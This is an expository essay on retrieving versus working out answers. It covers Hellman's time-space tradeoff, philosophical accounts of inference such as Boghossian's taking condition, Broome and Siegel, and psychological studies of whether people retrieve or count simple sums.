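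In 1990 Andrew Yao proved that dividing the storage by *t* must raise the time to at least about *t* operations. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul reach this limit when *t* is small. Nobody knows whether any method can reach it for larger values of *t*, where Hellman's method needs about *t*² operations.

### More than one scale

These cases suggest that retrieving an answer and working it out differ at least partly in degree, along several dimensions. Two are storage and the total number of operations, and Hellman's method trades one for the other. A third is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, since 19 gates can find a parity in 19 rounds or in five. A fourth is how much a stored answer must change to fit the question, as with the two valuations of the flat.

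A fifth factor is how much earlier results determine what to do next. Cryptographers study this separately. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) concerns the time and storage needed by non-adaptive methods, which settle all their queries in advance. Hellman's method is adaptive because each application of *f* starts from the result of the last. Interpolation is non-adaptive because the number 2.345 alone determines which two entries to read.

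Methods can differ by degree in the share of answers they retrieve, even though any given answer either was stored beforehand or was not. If *f* takes the secret key to 2, Hellman's attacker has to apply *f* three times, getting 9, 4 and 11, before going back to the start of the chain and finding that the key is 7. That key was already in the table, but locating it took a good deal of calculation. If *f* takes the key to 11, the attacker recognises the stored end at once but has to work through 2 and 9 to reach the key, 4, which was never stored. In chains of 100 steps, about one key in a hundred is a stored starting point like 7, and this share falls gradually as the chains get longer.

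## What philosophers require of an inference

A computer running Hellman's method computes the secret key, but it is less clear that the computer infers the key. Epistemologists, philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, usually use "inference" to mean something a person does with beliefs, and many require more than a series of steps.

### The same thoughts by different routes

Ada and Ben wake up and remember that it rained last night. Both know that rain makes the streets wet, and both then think that the streets are wet. Ada reaches this thought by combining the two things she knows. Ben learned a nursery rhyme about rain and wet streets as a child, and ever since, remembering rain has made him think that the streets are wet. Their thoughts have the same contents, but only Ada has inferred anything. If they heard that the council had put a roof over every street, Ada would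 stop drawing the conclusion, but Ben would still have the thought whenever he remembered rain.

Ada's inference is the main example in Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012). He argues that inferring takes more than having one belief cause another, and borrows a story from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helps cause his belief about the shirt, but he doesn't infer the stain from her presence. To show that the roundabout route through the coffee isn't the reason, Boghossian adds a habitually depressed man in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" directly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. This man isn't inferring the second thought from the first either.

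### The taking condition

According to Boghossian, the depressed man doesn't take his having fun to support the claim about suffering. Under the taking condition, a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. Boghossian adapts the condition from Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, who described inferring as making a judgment because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Frege's version requires the premises to be true and to justify the conclusion, but Boghossian's requires only that the person believe the premises and take them to support the conclusion, even if they are false or don't support it.

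He thinks the condition captures the fact that reasoning is something people do to find out what follows from their beliefs, not something that merely happens to them or in some part of their brains. In a later paper, *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he lists what epistemologists need from the notion of inference: someone who infers makes the premises their reason for believing the conclusion, the reason can be good or bad, and other people can hold the person responsible for it, as they would not for good or bad digestion.

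The condition also explains two smaller puzzles. A scientist who hears that an argument makes its conclusion likely but not certain may be content, while a mathematician should be worried. Their premises might support their conclusions equally well, so the difference must lie in how much support each of them took the premises to give. The second puzzle is about Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for powers above two, no two positive whole numbers raised to a power add up to a third raised to the same power. The theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but it seems an ordinary person couldn't infer it from them in one step. According to Boghossian, this is because an ordinary person who hasn't followed a proof cannot take the axioms to support the theorem. Such a person could still have an excellent reason to believe the theorem after finding it in a list of proved results,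 but the reason would come from the list rather than the axioms.

Boghossian admits that the condition does not say how taking the premises to support a conclusion has to cause someone to draw it. A man might take the rain to show that the streets are wet, faint from the effort, and believe they are wet only because he wakes up on one. So the condition does not solve the problem in the spilled coffee example.

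### The Tortoise's notebook

It is natural to think that taking premises to support a conclusion means believing that they do. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows what goes wrong if that belief becomes another premise. The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal some third thing, they equal one another.
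- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, Achilles writes it down, and the Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. He also grants D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E, which adds D to the conditions. Some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise says there are several million more to come.

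Ada would be in the same trouble if taking her premises to support her conclusion were a further premise. She would need a third premise, that the first two support the conclusion, before she could infer anything from them. She would then need a fourth to infer from all three, and so on, so she would never reach the conclusion that the streets are wet. *Inferential Seemings* concludes that a person's appreciation of the support for a conclusion must be able to guide an inference without becoming another premise.

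Machines have the same difference between what they store and what they do with it. Suppose someone took the Turing machine that adds one and copied its six rows onto its tape. The copied rows would be more symbols, and the machine would still need rows built into it to do anything with them. Similarly, a reader who couldn't follow the instructions in Levesque's pamphlet would gain nothing from an extra page telling them to do so.

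Boghossian considers whether the belief about support could be a background belief, which plays a part in the inference without being a premise. But a premise differs from a background belief in that the conclusion rests on it, and a theory of inference has to explain what it is for a conclusion to rest on something. He then considers an account based on rules. If Ada's mind follows modus ponens, which goes from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", perhaps she takes her premises to support her conclusion just by following that rule.

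A similar problem arises with following a rule. Someone with the rule "Answer every email at once" notices that an email has arrived, recalls the rule, and infers that they must answer it. If following a rule always involves inference and inference always involves following a rule, nobody could begin doing either. Boghossian (2012) accepted that rule-following can't be analysed further, and suggested that reasoning might be as hard to explain in scientific terms as consciousness. Wright (2012) agreed that moving the rule to an unconscious part of the mind wouldn't help as long as the taking condition stands, and concluded that philosophers should drop the condition.

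By 2018 Boghossian thought he could stop the regress. In basic cases, he says, people take premises to support a conclusion because of an intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion follows. They don't have to infer that it follows, and they can act on the intuition without a further inference. Similarly, a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to the left, and a forehand if it comes to the right, just plays the shot. In quick inferences like Ada's, where nobody notices any thought about support, he says people tacitly take the premises to support the conclusion. People who have used a phone for years no longer think about the steps for unlocking it, but the steps still guide their fingers, and they try to recall them when something goes wrong.

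The example of the tennis player answers Carroll well because it shows how a general intention can control particular actions without becoming a premise. Tacit taking is harder to assess. The phone's owner once learned the steps explicitly, but few people learned modus ponens that way. And if Ada's tacit taking is only her readiness to draw such conclusions, it is close to the dispositions that Boghossian said were not enough.

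### Broome and the possibility of checking

In *Responses* (2016), John Broome builds his account from dispositions of this kind. On his view, a person reasons by following a rule to operate on the contents of their beliefs or intentions and arrive at a new belief or intention. Ada operates on "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet", and comes to believe "the streets are wet".

The rule covers far more than weather. In an example of Boghossian's, someone who believes that a Malament–Hogarth spacetime has no Cauchy surface, and that *x* is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, can infer that *x* has no Cauchy surface while knowing almost nothing about such spacetimes or surfaces. They didn't have to learn this inference separately from the one about rain.

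Broome has to say how following a rule differs from merely behaving in a regular way. He imagines a pupil who answers "1004" when asked for 1000 + 2. The pupil might think that addition stops at 1,000 and be picking a number at random, or might think that there is a right answer and that this is it. Only in the second case does the answer "seem right", which for Broome means that the pupil recognises that it could be wrong and that it would make sense to check. This helps distinguish Ada from Ben, because only Ada has reasoning she could go back over to look for a mistake.

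If an answer is right whenever it seems right, there is no standard for it to meet. Broome finds a standard in repetition. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers, on paper or with a calculator, may slip on one attempt, so they repeat the sum. The answer that would keep coming up is right by their own rule, even if they have an odd way of adding. Broome accepts that their rule may differ from ordinary addition in the way Kripke's sceptic imagines, but says they would still be reasoning.

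Broome grants that people who reason from some beliefs to another have an implicit belief that the premises imply the conclusion, because their disposition to reason amounts to one. But he denies that this belief makes the process reasoning. Similarly, he says, humans have two legs and the right to vote, but having two legs doesn't give them that right. His account therefore meets Carroll's challenge without adding a premise.

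Boghossian objects that a disposition only causes people to go from one belief to another and doesn't guide them. He also says that the rule a person follows should explain their dispositions, which it can't do if it consists of them. Broome (2012) had answered that even a disposition to follow a rule blindly is more than mere causation because of the way it works. In 2016 he added that in a world governed by causes, only people's dispositions and circumstances can explain their behaviour. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether he has identified the right dispositions.

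### Reasoning that aims at the truth

McHugh and Way, in *What is Reasoning?*, think that following a rule when revising one's beliefs is not enough for reasoning. They use an example Broome had discussed, a rule that takes a person from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the snow will melt" to the belief that they hear trumpets. Broome says that someone who follows this rule is reasoning, though very badly. McHugh and Way answer that a person could follow it while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets, and that this person needn't be reasoning. They also describe someone terrified of spiders who follows the rule of dropping any thought that there is a spider nearby. This person might well revise their beliefs by following the rule, but they would do so to stay calm.

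McHugh and Way conclude that reasoning must aim at what they call fitting attitudes, which means true beliefs and intentions to do things worth doing. A person who reasons badly still has this aim, just as a blunt knife is still a knife and is still for cutting. They compare reasoning with building a house, which one can't do without aiming to provide shelter, and contrast it with chess, which one can play without trying to win.

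The aim would cause another regress if people had to infer which steps would serve it. McHugh and Way therefore say that the aim guides people through their sensitivity to where their rules lead. Someone who usually believes what others tell them won't do so when the speaker is a known liar. And if "p" and "if p, then q" lead to a conclusion that seems very unlikely, a sensible person may give up one of the premises instead of accepting it. An answer table has no such sensitivity, so an absurd entry stays the same unless an editor notices it.

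On their account, a reasoner doesn't strictly have to meet the taking condition. If taking means believing that the premises support the conclusion, they agree with Boghossian that the condition asks too much. If it only means treating the premises as support, they think it is just another name for reasoning from those premises. But they still have to explain why it sounds absurd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think that they are wet." They say the speaker is aiming at the truth while using a method that the speaker admits won't lead there.

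Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, finds this explanation unsatisfying. There is reason to agree with him, since people often knowingly use poor methods, for lack of better ones, without seeming to contradict themselves. A man who says "I'm looking for my keys under the lamp, though they're probably not there" may be foolish, but his remark makes sense. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) compares the remark about the rain to Moore's paradox, the oddness of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it." It proposes that accounts of inference should have to explain this oddness, and that this is a better test of them than the taking condition.

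### Inferences that nobody notices

The accounts so far concern conscious reasoning by a person. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, start from psychology and argue that people draw many inferences quickly and unconsciously. They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, who showed people a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for two and a half seconds, then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice. This made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" instead did not make "p" easier to process. An association between the two parts of the sentence would presumably have worked in both directions, so the result suggests that people had applied modus ponens unconsciously.

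Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that a mind makes a "bare inferential transition" when three conditions are met. First, the starting thought and the resulting thought both have parts arranged in a structure, as the words of a sentence do. Second, the mind is built so that a thought with the first structure produces a thought with the second unless something interferes. Third, nothing else is responsible for the step. Their account avoids Carroll's regress because it doesn't require the mind to contain a statement of the rule.

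They also distinguish inference from association by whether new information can stop one thought from leading to another. Suppose a woman eats a banana every morning and thinks about breakfast every evening. In time, the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" may trigger "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" by habit alone. If she then learned that bananas are really red and that someone had tricked her all her life, she would stop inferring that her breakfast will be yellow. But the information wouldn't break the habit. She would have to think about bananas many times without then thinking of yellow.

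On this account, not every built-in rule is a rule of inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system built to go straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". Its rule is not a logical one, because it depends on the thoughts being about rain and streets rather than on their structure. An entry in an answer table is a rule of this kind, so they have a clear reason to deny that lookup is inference, a reason that doesn't depend on consciousness or responsibility.

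Their view also has a drawback. It counts going from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" as an inference only if the person also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise it is an association, however sensible. They accept this and predict that, in people who don't use the extra thought, repeated exposure to one idea without the other would weaken the step. Structure also helps less than one might expect. One of their sample rules goes from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow". The hunter's dictionary had an entry of the same form, and applying the rule to its wooden duck would wrongly make it a duck.

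Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add a richer kind of inference for cases closer to Boghossian's, in which the person is also disposed to think "this, therefore that". A logician who rejects modus ponens might still apply it unconsciously, but would not endorse the step. Hilary Kornblith's broader proposal counts any transition between mental states that depends on their contents as reasoning. Boghossian says this may suit animals, the visual system and machines, but leaves out what makes people responsible for their conclusions. He could say the same about bare transitions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that they aim to describe a mental process, not to assign responsibility for it.

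### The kind clerk and the pepperoni pizza

Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, keeps the link between inference and good and bad reasons but drops the requirement that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion. In one example, someone queuing at a post office listens to the clerk and concludes that she is kind. They are responding to her tone of voice, her facial expressions and the way she handles the parcels, but couldn't say that they are. In another, a woman who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one and decides that it is disgusting. Without realising it, she is responding to the salt, the grease, some moral arguments against eating meat, and the fact that a person she dislikes loves pepperoni.

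Siegel counts both as inferences because the conclusions are better or worse depending on what led to them. The enemy's taste in pizza is a poor reason, and the salt may be a better one. But neither person could discover why they reached their conclusion just by thinking about it.

A defender of the taking condition might say that the person in the queue tacitly takes the clerk's manner to show kindness. Siegel considers two versions of this reply. In the first, the person thinks that something or other about the clerk shows that she is kind. But the clerk's particular tone and expressions led to the conclusion, and this vague thought is at most another effect of them. In the second, the person takes those particular features to show kindness but can never become aware of doing so. Siegel finds it hard to see what this would add to the fact that the person responds to those features.

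She herself proposes that inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information that ends in a conclusion. She contrasts it with other things that minds do rather than defining it. Someone who knows that a café is closed on Mondays may still plan to have lunch there on Monday because they don't use what they know. One phrase can bring another to mind because they rhyme, and thinking of salt can make someone think of pepper, whatever they believe about either. She also questions Boghossian's example of the depressed man. He may well see his own fun as a rare exception and conclude from this that the world is full of suffering, in which case he is inferring after all.

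This is a fair criticism of the example, because it says too little about what goes on in the man's mind. Siegel's examples also make it hard to insist that people can always discover what their own inferences are based on. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, likewise argues that the taking condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they have gained by inference. But Siegel doesn't analyze the response, the most important notion in her account, so the account helps less with unfamiliar cases than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's three conditions do.

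### A dictionary, a table, a pamphlet and a calculator

A printed dictionary makes no inferences on any of these accounts, because it has no thoughts that could lead to others. Boghossian distinguishes an argument, which is a set of claims with one marked as the conclusion, from an inference, which is a movement of thought. A dictionary that printed every step from "puppy" to "animal" would contain at most an argument.

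A person who reads out "2,146" from a table of products, with no opinion about whether it is correct, doesn't infer the product either. But most people who consult a table trust it, so they go from "the table gives 2,146" to "the product is 2,146", much as they go from "she said so" to "it is so". All five accounts can count this as an inference, although the person has done no multiplication. The premises are about the table, and the person uses 37 and 58 only to find the right entry.

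Levesque says that the person with Book B adds without knowing that the marks are numbers. That may be right, but they can't infer what the sum is, because they have no beliefs about sums. They can infer which row of marks the book requires for this sheet. By contrast, the person who reasons about Cauchy surfaces at least knows that the subject is spacetime.

Boghossian explicitly excludes calculators, saying that people hold only a calculator's designers, builders or users responsible. The other verdicts below come from applying each account's conditions to the cases. For the two people, the conclusion is that their answer is the right one for the question or the sheet.

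| What inference requires | Dictionary | Person reading out a table | Person using Book B | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | No | If they take the entry as support | If they take the steps as support | No |
| Following a rule, with room for checking | No | If they follow a rule of trusting the table | Yes | No |
| Aiming at the truth | No | If they want the right answer | If they want the right marks | No |
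| A built-in logical rule | No | If they think "what the table gives is right" | Where they apply an instruction to a case | Probably not |
| Responding to information | No | If the entry convinces them | If the steps convince them | No |

None of these verdicts depends on the number of steps. In the epistemologists' sense of inference, a calculator may go through hundreds of dependent operations without inferring anything, while a person who trusts a table can infer an answer after looking up a single entry.

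The accounts disagree more when the cases change slightly. Suppose someone follows Book B and finds themselves believing its results, even though they think its author filled in the table at random. Broome would say they are reasoning, though badly, because they follow a rule and could check whether they had followed it correctly. Boghossian would say they don't infer, because they don't take the steps to support the result, and McHugh and Way would probably agree, because the process isn't guided by an interest in the truth. Suppose instead that a user has practised for so long that the right marks just strike them as right, and they can no longer say what they are responding to. Siegel can still call this an inference, but Boghossian can do so only if the user unconsciously takes the marks on the sheet to support the answer.

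Unlike the others, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish logical steps from associations and fixed routines. A beginner who reads "for 7 and 8, write 15", sees a 7 and an 8, and concludes that they should write 15 takes a logical step, because they have applied a general instruction to a case. A user who has memorised the table goes straight from 7 and 8 to 15, which is either an association or a fixed routine like the one about rain. Practice has therefore replaced an inference with a retrieval, though the user still infers when they apply the general instructions for carrying.

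The calculator also comes closest to qualifying under their account. Its rules are built in and depend on the positions of the digits. It falls short because a row of digits isn't a thought and the rules are about numbers, not logical form. A program that applied modus ponens to stored sentences would come closer still, if its sentences counted as thoughts. Lawrence and Maasch, who define reasoning as the exact application of rules, would count what the calculator does as reasoning.

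Boghossian excludes it for a different reason. He openly stipulates that the notion of inference that interests him involves responsibility, so no improvement in how a machine computes would be enough by itself to make it capable of inference. Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, gives another reason for saying that a simple robot can't reason. The robot has beliefs, but it can't ask itself whether they are consistent or whether one follows from another, and then let the answer affect what it believes. A calculator also lacks this ability, but a different machine might have it.

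## Remembering and working out in people

Someone who has memorised the table in Levesque's pamphlet goes straight from 7 and 8 to 15, while a beginner has to follow an instruction. Children seem to go through a similar change. A six-year-old may add 5 and 3 by counting "six, seven, eight", and a few years later she says "eight" at once. She may have memorised the answer or learned to count very quickly. Psychologists have tried to find out which, mainly by timing people.

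### Counting up from the larger number

Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Counting Models for Performance Data Addition Facts*, timed thirty first-grade children on sums with totals of up to five. They imagined that each child had a mental counter that could jump straight to a number or go up by one. If setting the counter takes time α and each increase takes time β, an answer that needs *x* increases takes

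T = α + βx.

Their five models differ only in where the counting starts. To add 1 and 4, a child who starts from zero and counts both numbers needs five increases. A child who starts from the smaller number needs four, and one who starts from the larger needs only one. (The other two models always start from the first number or always from the second.)

The model in which children start from the larger number fitted best, with α at 3.26 seconds and each increase taking 0.71 seconds. The children took 2.85 seconds on average for 0 + 5 but 4.49 seconds for 1 + 4. Counting everything from zero would take five steps in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Teachers had generally not taught the children any particular method.

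Suppes and Groen didn't conclude that the children must have counted this way. With such small sums, *x* is never more than 2, and children may have special rules for adding 0 or 1. They also pointed out that a child might look the answer up in a mental table. If scanning the table takes time, this model can predict exactly the same response times as counting.

### The adult slope

In 1972 Groen and Parkman repeated the test with sums up to 5 + 4. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, report that first-graders took 410 milliseconds longer for each increase of one in the smaller number, except on ties such as 3 + 3, which they answered quickly however large the numbers were. For adults, the increase was only 20 milliseconds.

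Adults count silently at about one number every 150 milliseconds, so 20 milliseconds seemed much too fast for counting. Groen and Parkman concluded that adults usually retrieve the answer, which takes about the same time for every sum, but have to count about 5 per cent of the time, when retrieval fails. If they count at the children's speed, the average increase per step is 5 per cent of 410 milliseconds, or about 20. On this explanation, the 20-millisecond figure comes from averaging many retrieved answers with a few counted ones.

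Other psychologists suggested that retrieval itself takes longer for larger sums. *Storage and retrieval of addition facts* (Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues, 2001) describes several such theories. In one, people search a mental table outwards from zero, so they take longer to reach larger sums. In another, people retrieve small sums faster because they have practised them more. In a third, similar sums interfere with one another, and the interference is greater for larger sums. Butterworth and colleagues propose that people store 5 + 3 but not 3 + 5, and have to work out which number is larger before they can find the answer.

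Response times that rise with the size of the numbers are therefore weak evidence of counting. A reader who searched a dictionary from the front would take longer to find "zebra" than "bee", even though both are lookups.

### A race between counting and memory

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) explains how practice could turn counting into retrieval. According to his theory, people store a separate memory, or instance, each time they solve a problem. When they see the problem again, their usual method, such as counting, races against the retrieval of each stored instance, and whichever finishes first determines the response.

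More practice adds more instances, which improves the chance that at least one will be retrieved quickly, so neither counting nor any single act of retrieval has to get faster. Suppose each instance independently has a 10 per cent chance of being retrieved before the count finishes. Counting then finishes first 90 per cent of the time with one instance, about 35 per cent with ten, and about 4 per cent with thirty.

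Additional instances help less and less, because the fastest is already quick and hard to beat. Logan shows that response times should therefore fall roughly along the curve

RT = a + bN⁻ᶜ,

where *N* is the number of times the person has met the problem, *a* is the fastest time they can reach, *b* is how much they can improve, and *c* is how quickly they learn. Many theories of skill predict a curve like this for the average time. Logan's also predicts that the spread of the times will shrink with the same exponent, *c*.

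### Does A + 2 = C?

Logan gave adults sums they hadn't memorised, to watch them go through the change that children seem to go through. In alphabet arithmetic, A + 2 = C is true because C is two letters after A. Beginners usually count through the letters.

In *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (Logan and Klapp, 1991), eight people practised adding 2, 3, 4 or 5 to ten letters, either A to J or K to T. In each of twelve sessions, they judged whether 480 equations were true, and half were. Each extra letter to count added 486 milliseconds to the response time in the first session, but only 45 in the twelfth. For true equations with a 2, Logan's fitted curve falls from about 2.4 seconds on the first presentation to 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the seventy-second.

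In a thirteenth session, people switched to the half of the alphabet they hadn't practised, and each extra letter again added about 400 milliseconds. If they had simply become better at counting through letters, some of the improvement should have carried over. Logan took this as evidence that they had learned answers to particular problems.

The problems that added 5 didn't fit Logan's curve. After about 24 presentations, people suddenly began to improve faster on them. Many said they had deliberately memorised these problems because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he remembered E + 5 = J as the psychologist E. J. Gibson, and G + 5 = L as Gordon Logan.

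Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues, in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval*, argue that the problems with 5s distort the overall result. If people answer these hardest problems quickly from memory, the average increase in time per letter looks small even if they still count on the others. The researchers estimate that, with the 5s excluded, each letter still added about 125 milliseconds at the end of Logan and Klapp's experiment, close to the speed at which people silently recite the alphabet.

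They repeated the experiment with 19 people and 25 sessions. The table shows how many milliseconds each extra letter added for true equations, except for Logan and Klapp's figures, which come from their own overall analysis.

| Experiment | Session 1 | Session 12 | Session 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan and Klapp, all problems | 486 | 45 | – |
| Thevenot and colleagues, all problems | 472 | 163 | 108 |
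| Thevenot and colleagues, without the 5s | 536 | 286 | 217 |

People also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Six of the 19 never became faster on the 5s than on the 4s, and at the end each letter still added 265 milliseconds to their times. Another six became consistently faster on the 5s, and three of these later became faster on the 4s than on the 3s, as if they were memorising the problems from the hardest down. The other seven showed no stable pattern. When Thevenot and colleagues ran a second experiment that included 6s, times rose steadily up to the 5s instead of the 4s.

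These results are good evidence that many people keep counting after thousands of trials. They show that practice alone doesn't reliably replace counting with retrieval, but they don't rule out Logan's race model, since counting can keep finishing before retrieval for a long time if people remember the problems poorly.

The return to slow times on unfamiliar letters is also less decisive than it seems. Someone who has practised counting from A to J may have become faster at counting through those letters but not through P, Q and R, just as a pianist can play a practised passage quickly and still be slow at another.

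In two experiments with similar invented arithmetic, Timothy Rickard found that people had switched completely from calculating answers to remembering them by about the sixtieth exposure to each problem. But Logan's curve fitted the response times only when Rickard analysed calculated and remembered answers separately. He concluded that the switch to memory was real but that instance theory was the wrong explanation for it.

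### How a calculated sum becomes a stored fact

ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition, also shifts from calculation to memory, but it doesn't keep a separate memory of every attempt. Christian Lebiere used it to model arithmetic in his 1998 dissertation, which Davies (1999) summarises. The model has facts, called chunks, and rules for using them, called productions. The chunk for 2 + 3 = 5 stores the first number, the operator, the second number and the result separately.

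To add 4 and 3, the ACT-R model first tries to retrieve a chunk with the answer. If it can't, it counts up from 4. It retrieves the fact that 5 comes after 4, and tracks its steps by retrieving the fact that 1 comes after 0. It continues until it reaches 7 after three steps. Counting in ACT-R is therefore a computation that uses a step table of which number comes next.

After the model finds the answer, it stores the completed problem as a new chunk, 4 + 3 = 7, or strengthens that chunk if it already exists. A chunk's activation, which determines how easily the model can retrieve it, rises with use and falls with time. The model may therefore have to count out 4 + 3 many times before it can retrieve the 7. A program that stores each answer it computes is similar, but it can normally use the stored answer the next time.

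The model also stores its mistakes. If it miscounts 2 + 1 and gets 4, it may later retrieve the 4 without counting. It can also retrieve the wrong chunk when two are similar, such as 1 + 7 = 8 when the problem is 1 + 8. A wrong answer could therefore come from a new counting error, an old one that was stored, or a mix-up between two correct facts.

Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, describe the same change from using a rule to remembering examples. They think some of the best evidence for this change is that people respond faster to problems they have already seen.

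### Counting too fast to notice

Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that most adults make this change even for the easiest sums. They analysed the times of 91 students who each solved all 16 sums of two numbers from 1 to 4, six times each. Excluding ties (sums such as 2 + 2), the students took about 20 milliseconds longer each time either number went up by one.

Groen and Parkman had found a similar figure and thought it too small for counting. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest instead that practice has turned counting into a rapid scan along a mental number line. To add 3 and 2, a person moves to 3 and then two places further. They cite an estimate that people mentally run through a list of words they have just learned at about 40 milliseconds per word. The numbers are far more familiar than such a list, so 20 milliseconds per number seems possible.

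They also argue that retrieval theories can't easily explain why the times rise steadily with the numbers. All these sums are very easy and common, so it is hard to see why people would have learned 3 + 1 much better than 4 + 1. Saying the larger answers aloud doesn't account for the rise, because the same students took only 2 milliseconds longer per unit when they just read digits from 2 to 8.

As in alphabet arithmetic, people differed. The size of the numbers had almost no effect on the times of 15 of the 91 students, who were also the fastest, averaging 629 milliseconds. Barrouillet and Thevenot think these students mostly retrieved the answers. For another 44 students, times rose with the size of both numbers and averaged 761 milliseconds.

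Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, propose that people can count this way only when neither number is above 4, and that the counting is too fast for them to notice. People would then report that they remembered the answer. If this is right, asking people how they found an answer can't settle whether they retrieved it.

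Other evidence is that people add faster when they see the plus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers, while seeing a multiplication sign early doesn't make them multiply faster. People can't know from the sign alone which answer to retrieve, so seeing it may start a general procedure for adding. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, found this effect from around the age of 13 and concluded that children's counting becomes automatic at about that age. A brain-imaging study, *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, found that a region involved in young children's counting responds more strongly to the size of very small sums as children get older. If children were giving up counting, one might expect this response to weaken. However, a mental table arranged by size could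 use the same region.

Critics reply that the boundary at 4 is hard to find in the data. They also note that adults in the 2016 study added 1 and 4 faster than 2 and 3, although a scan from the start of the number line would cover five places in both cases. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, answer that the boundary disappears only if one leaves out sums of 9 and 10. They report that times don't rise for sums from 7 to 10 with a number above 4, whereas Campbell's theory of interference between similar sums predicts a rise.

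Campbell and Chen tested the theory in another way in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*. Like Evans's test, theirs relied on the idea that answers that share steps should improve together. Anyone who counts from 4 to 7 passes 5 and 6, so practising 4 + 3 should also help with 4 + 1 and 4 + 2. In alphabet arithmetic, practising B + 3 does make people faster at B + 1 and B + 2. Ordinary addition showed no such benefit in three experiments with 108 people.

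This is the most serious evidence against fast counting. Practising 4 + 3 does make people faster at 4 + 3, so defenders of fast counting can't explain the result by saying that adults have been counting for so long that a little more practice makes no difference.

The most recent study, *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (Andras and Macizo, 2026), also supports retrieval. Andras and Macizo tested 61 first and sixth graders. Larger ties took the younger children longer but not the older ones, which suggests that children come to remember them. For other sums, size made a difference in both grades. Andras and Macizo argue that this fits retrieval theories better than a theory that treats sums of numbers up to 4 as a special case. But if Poletti and colleagues are right that counting becomes automatic around 13, the older children may have been slightly too young to show it.

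The evidence for retrieval is strong for ties, such as 3 + 3, and for some people, but mixed for other very small sums. An adult who answers "five" to 3 + 2 without noticing any steps may still have gone through several.

### Believing a theorem after forgetting the proof

Even someone who clearly retrieves an answer may have first come to believe it by reasoning. Suppose Maya proved at school that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². She started with one dot, added an L-shaped border of three to make a two-by-two square, then a border of five to make a three-by-three square, and saw that this would always work because each border needs two more dots than the last. Thirty years later, she remembers the theorem but not the proof.

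When someone asks Maya what the first *n* odd numbers add up to, she retrieves the answer. At least under the taking condition, she doesn't infer it, because she has no premises in mind that she could take to support the answer. It is less clear whether her belief still rests on the inference she made at school.

In *Content Preservation* (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge discusses proofs too long to hold in mind at once. Roderick Chisholm had argued that anyone who relies on memory during a proof is using premises about what they remember, so the result isn't purely a priori, or independent of experience. Burge replies that memory usually preserves earlier steps and their justification, rather than adding premises. Otherwise every long proof about numbers would be partly about the mathematician's past. A mathematician who reaches line 20 and needs line 3 doesn't argue "I remember establishing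 line 3, so it is probably true." She just uses line 3, with the justification she already had.

If memory can preserve a justification for ten minutes, it can presumably do so for thirty years. On this view, Maya's proof still justifies her belief, although she can no longer produce the proof.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept because they think a person must be able to become aware of whatever justifies their belief. For them, Maya illustrates the problem of forgotten evidence, which Gilbert Harman and Alvin Goldman discussed. People have forgotten how they learned most of what they know, so if knowledge requires reasons they can still recall, they know very little.

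One response is that remembering something clearly is itself a reason to believe it. But suppose Maya's proof had contained a bad mistake. While she remembered the proof, her belief was badly supported. If a clear memory of the conclusion is enough to justify believing it, then forgetting the proof made her belief justified, which seems wrong. Goldman makes a similar point about a woman who believes broccoli is healthy but has forgotten where she read it. He argues that whether her belief is justified depends partly on whether she read it in a respectable newspaper or a sensational tabloid, even if she can no longer tell which it was.

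Others will say that the woman is reasonable in both cases, since she has no reason to doubt her memory. That also seems right, but it is compatible with Goldman's point, because someone can be blameless for keeping a belief that had poor support from the start.

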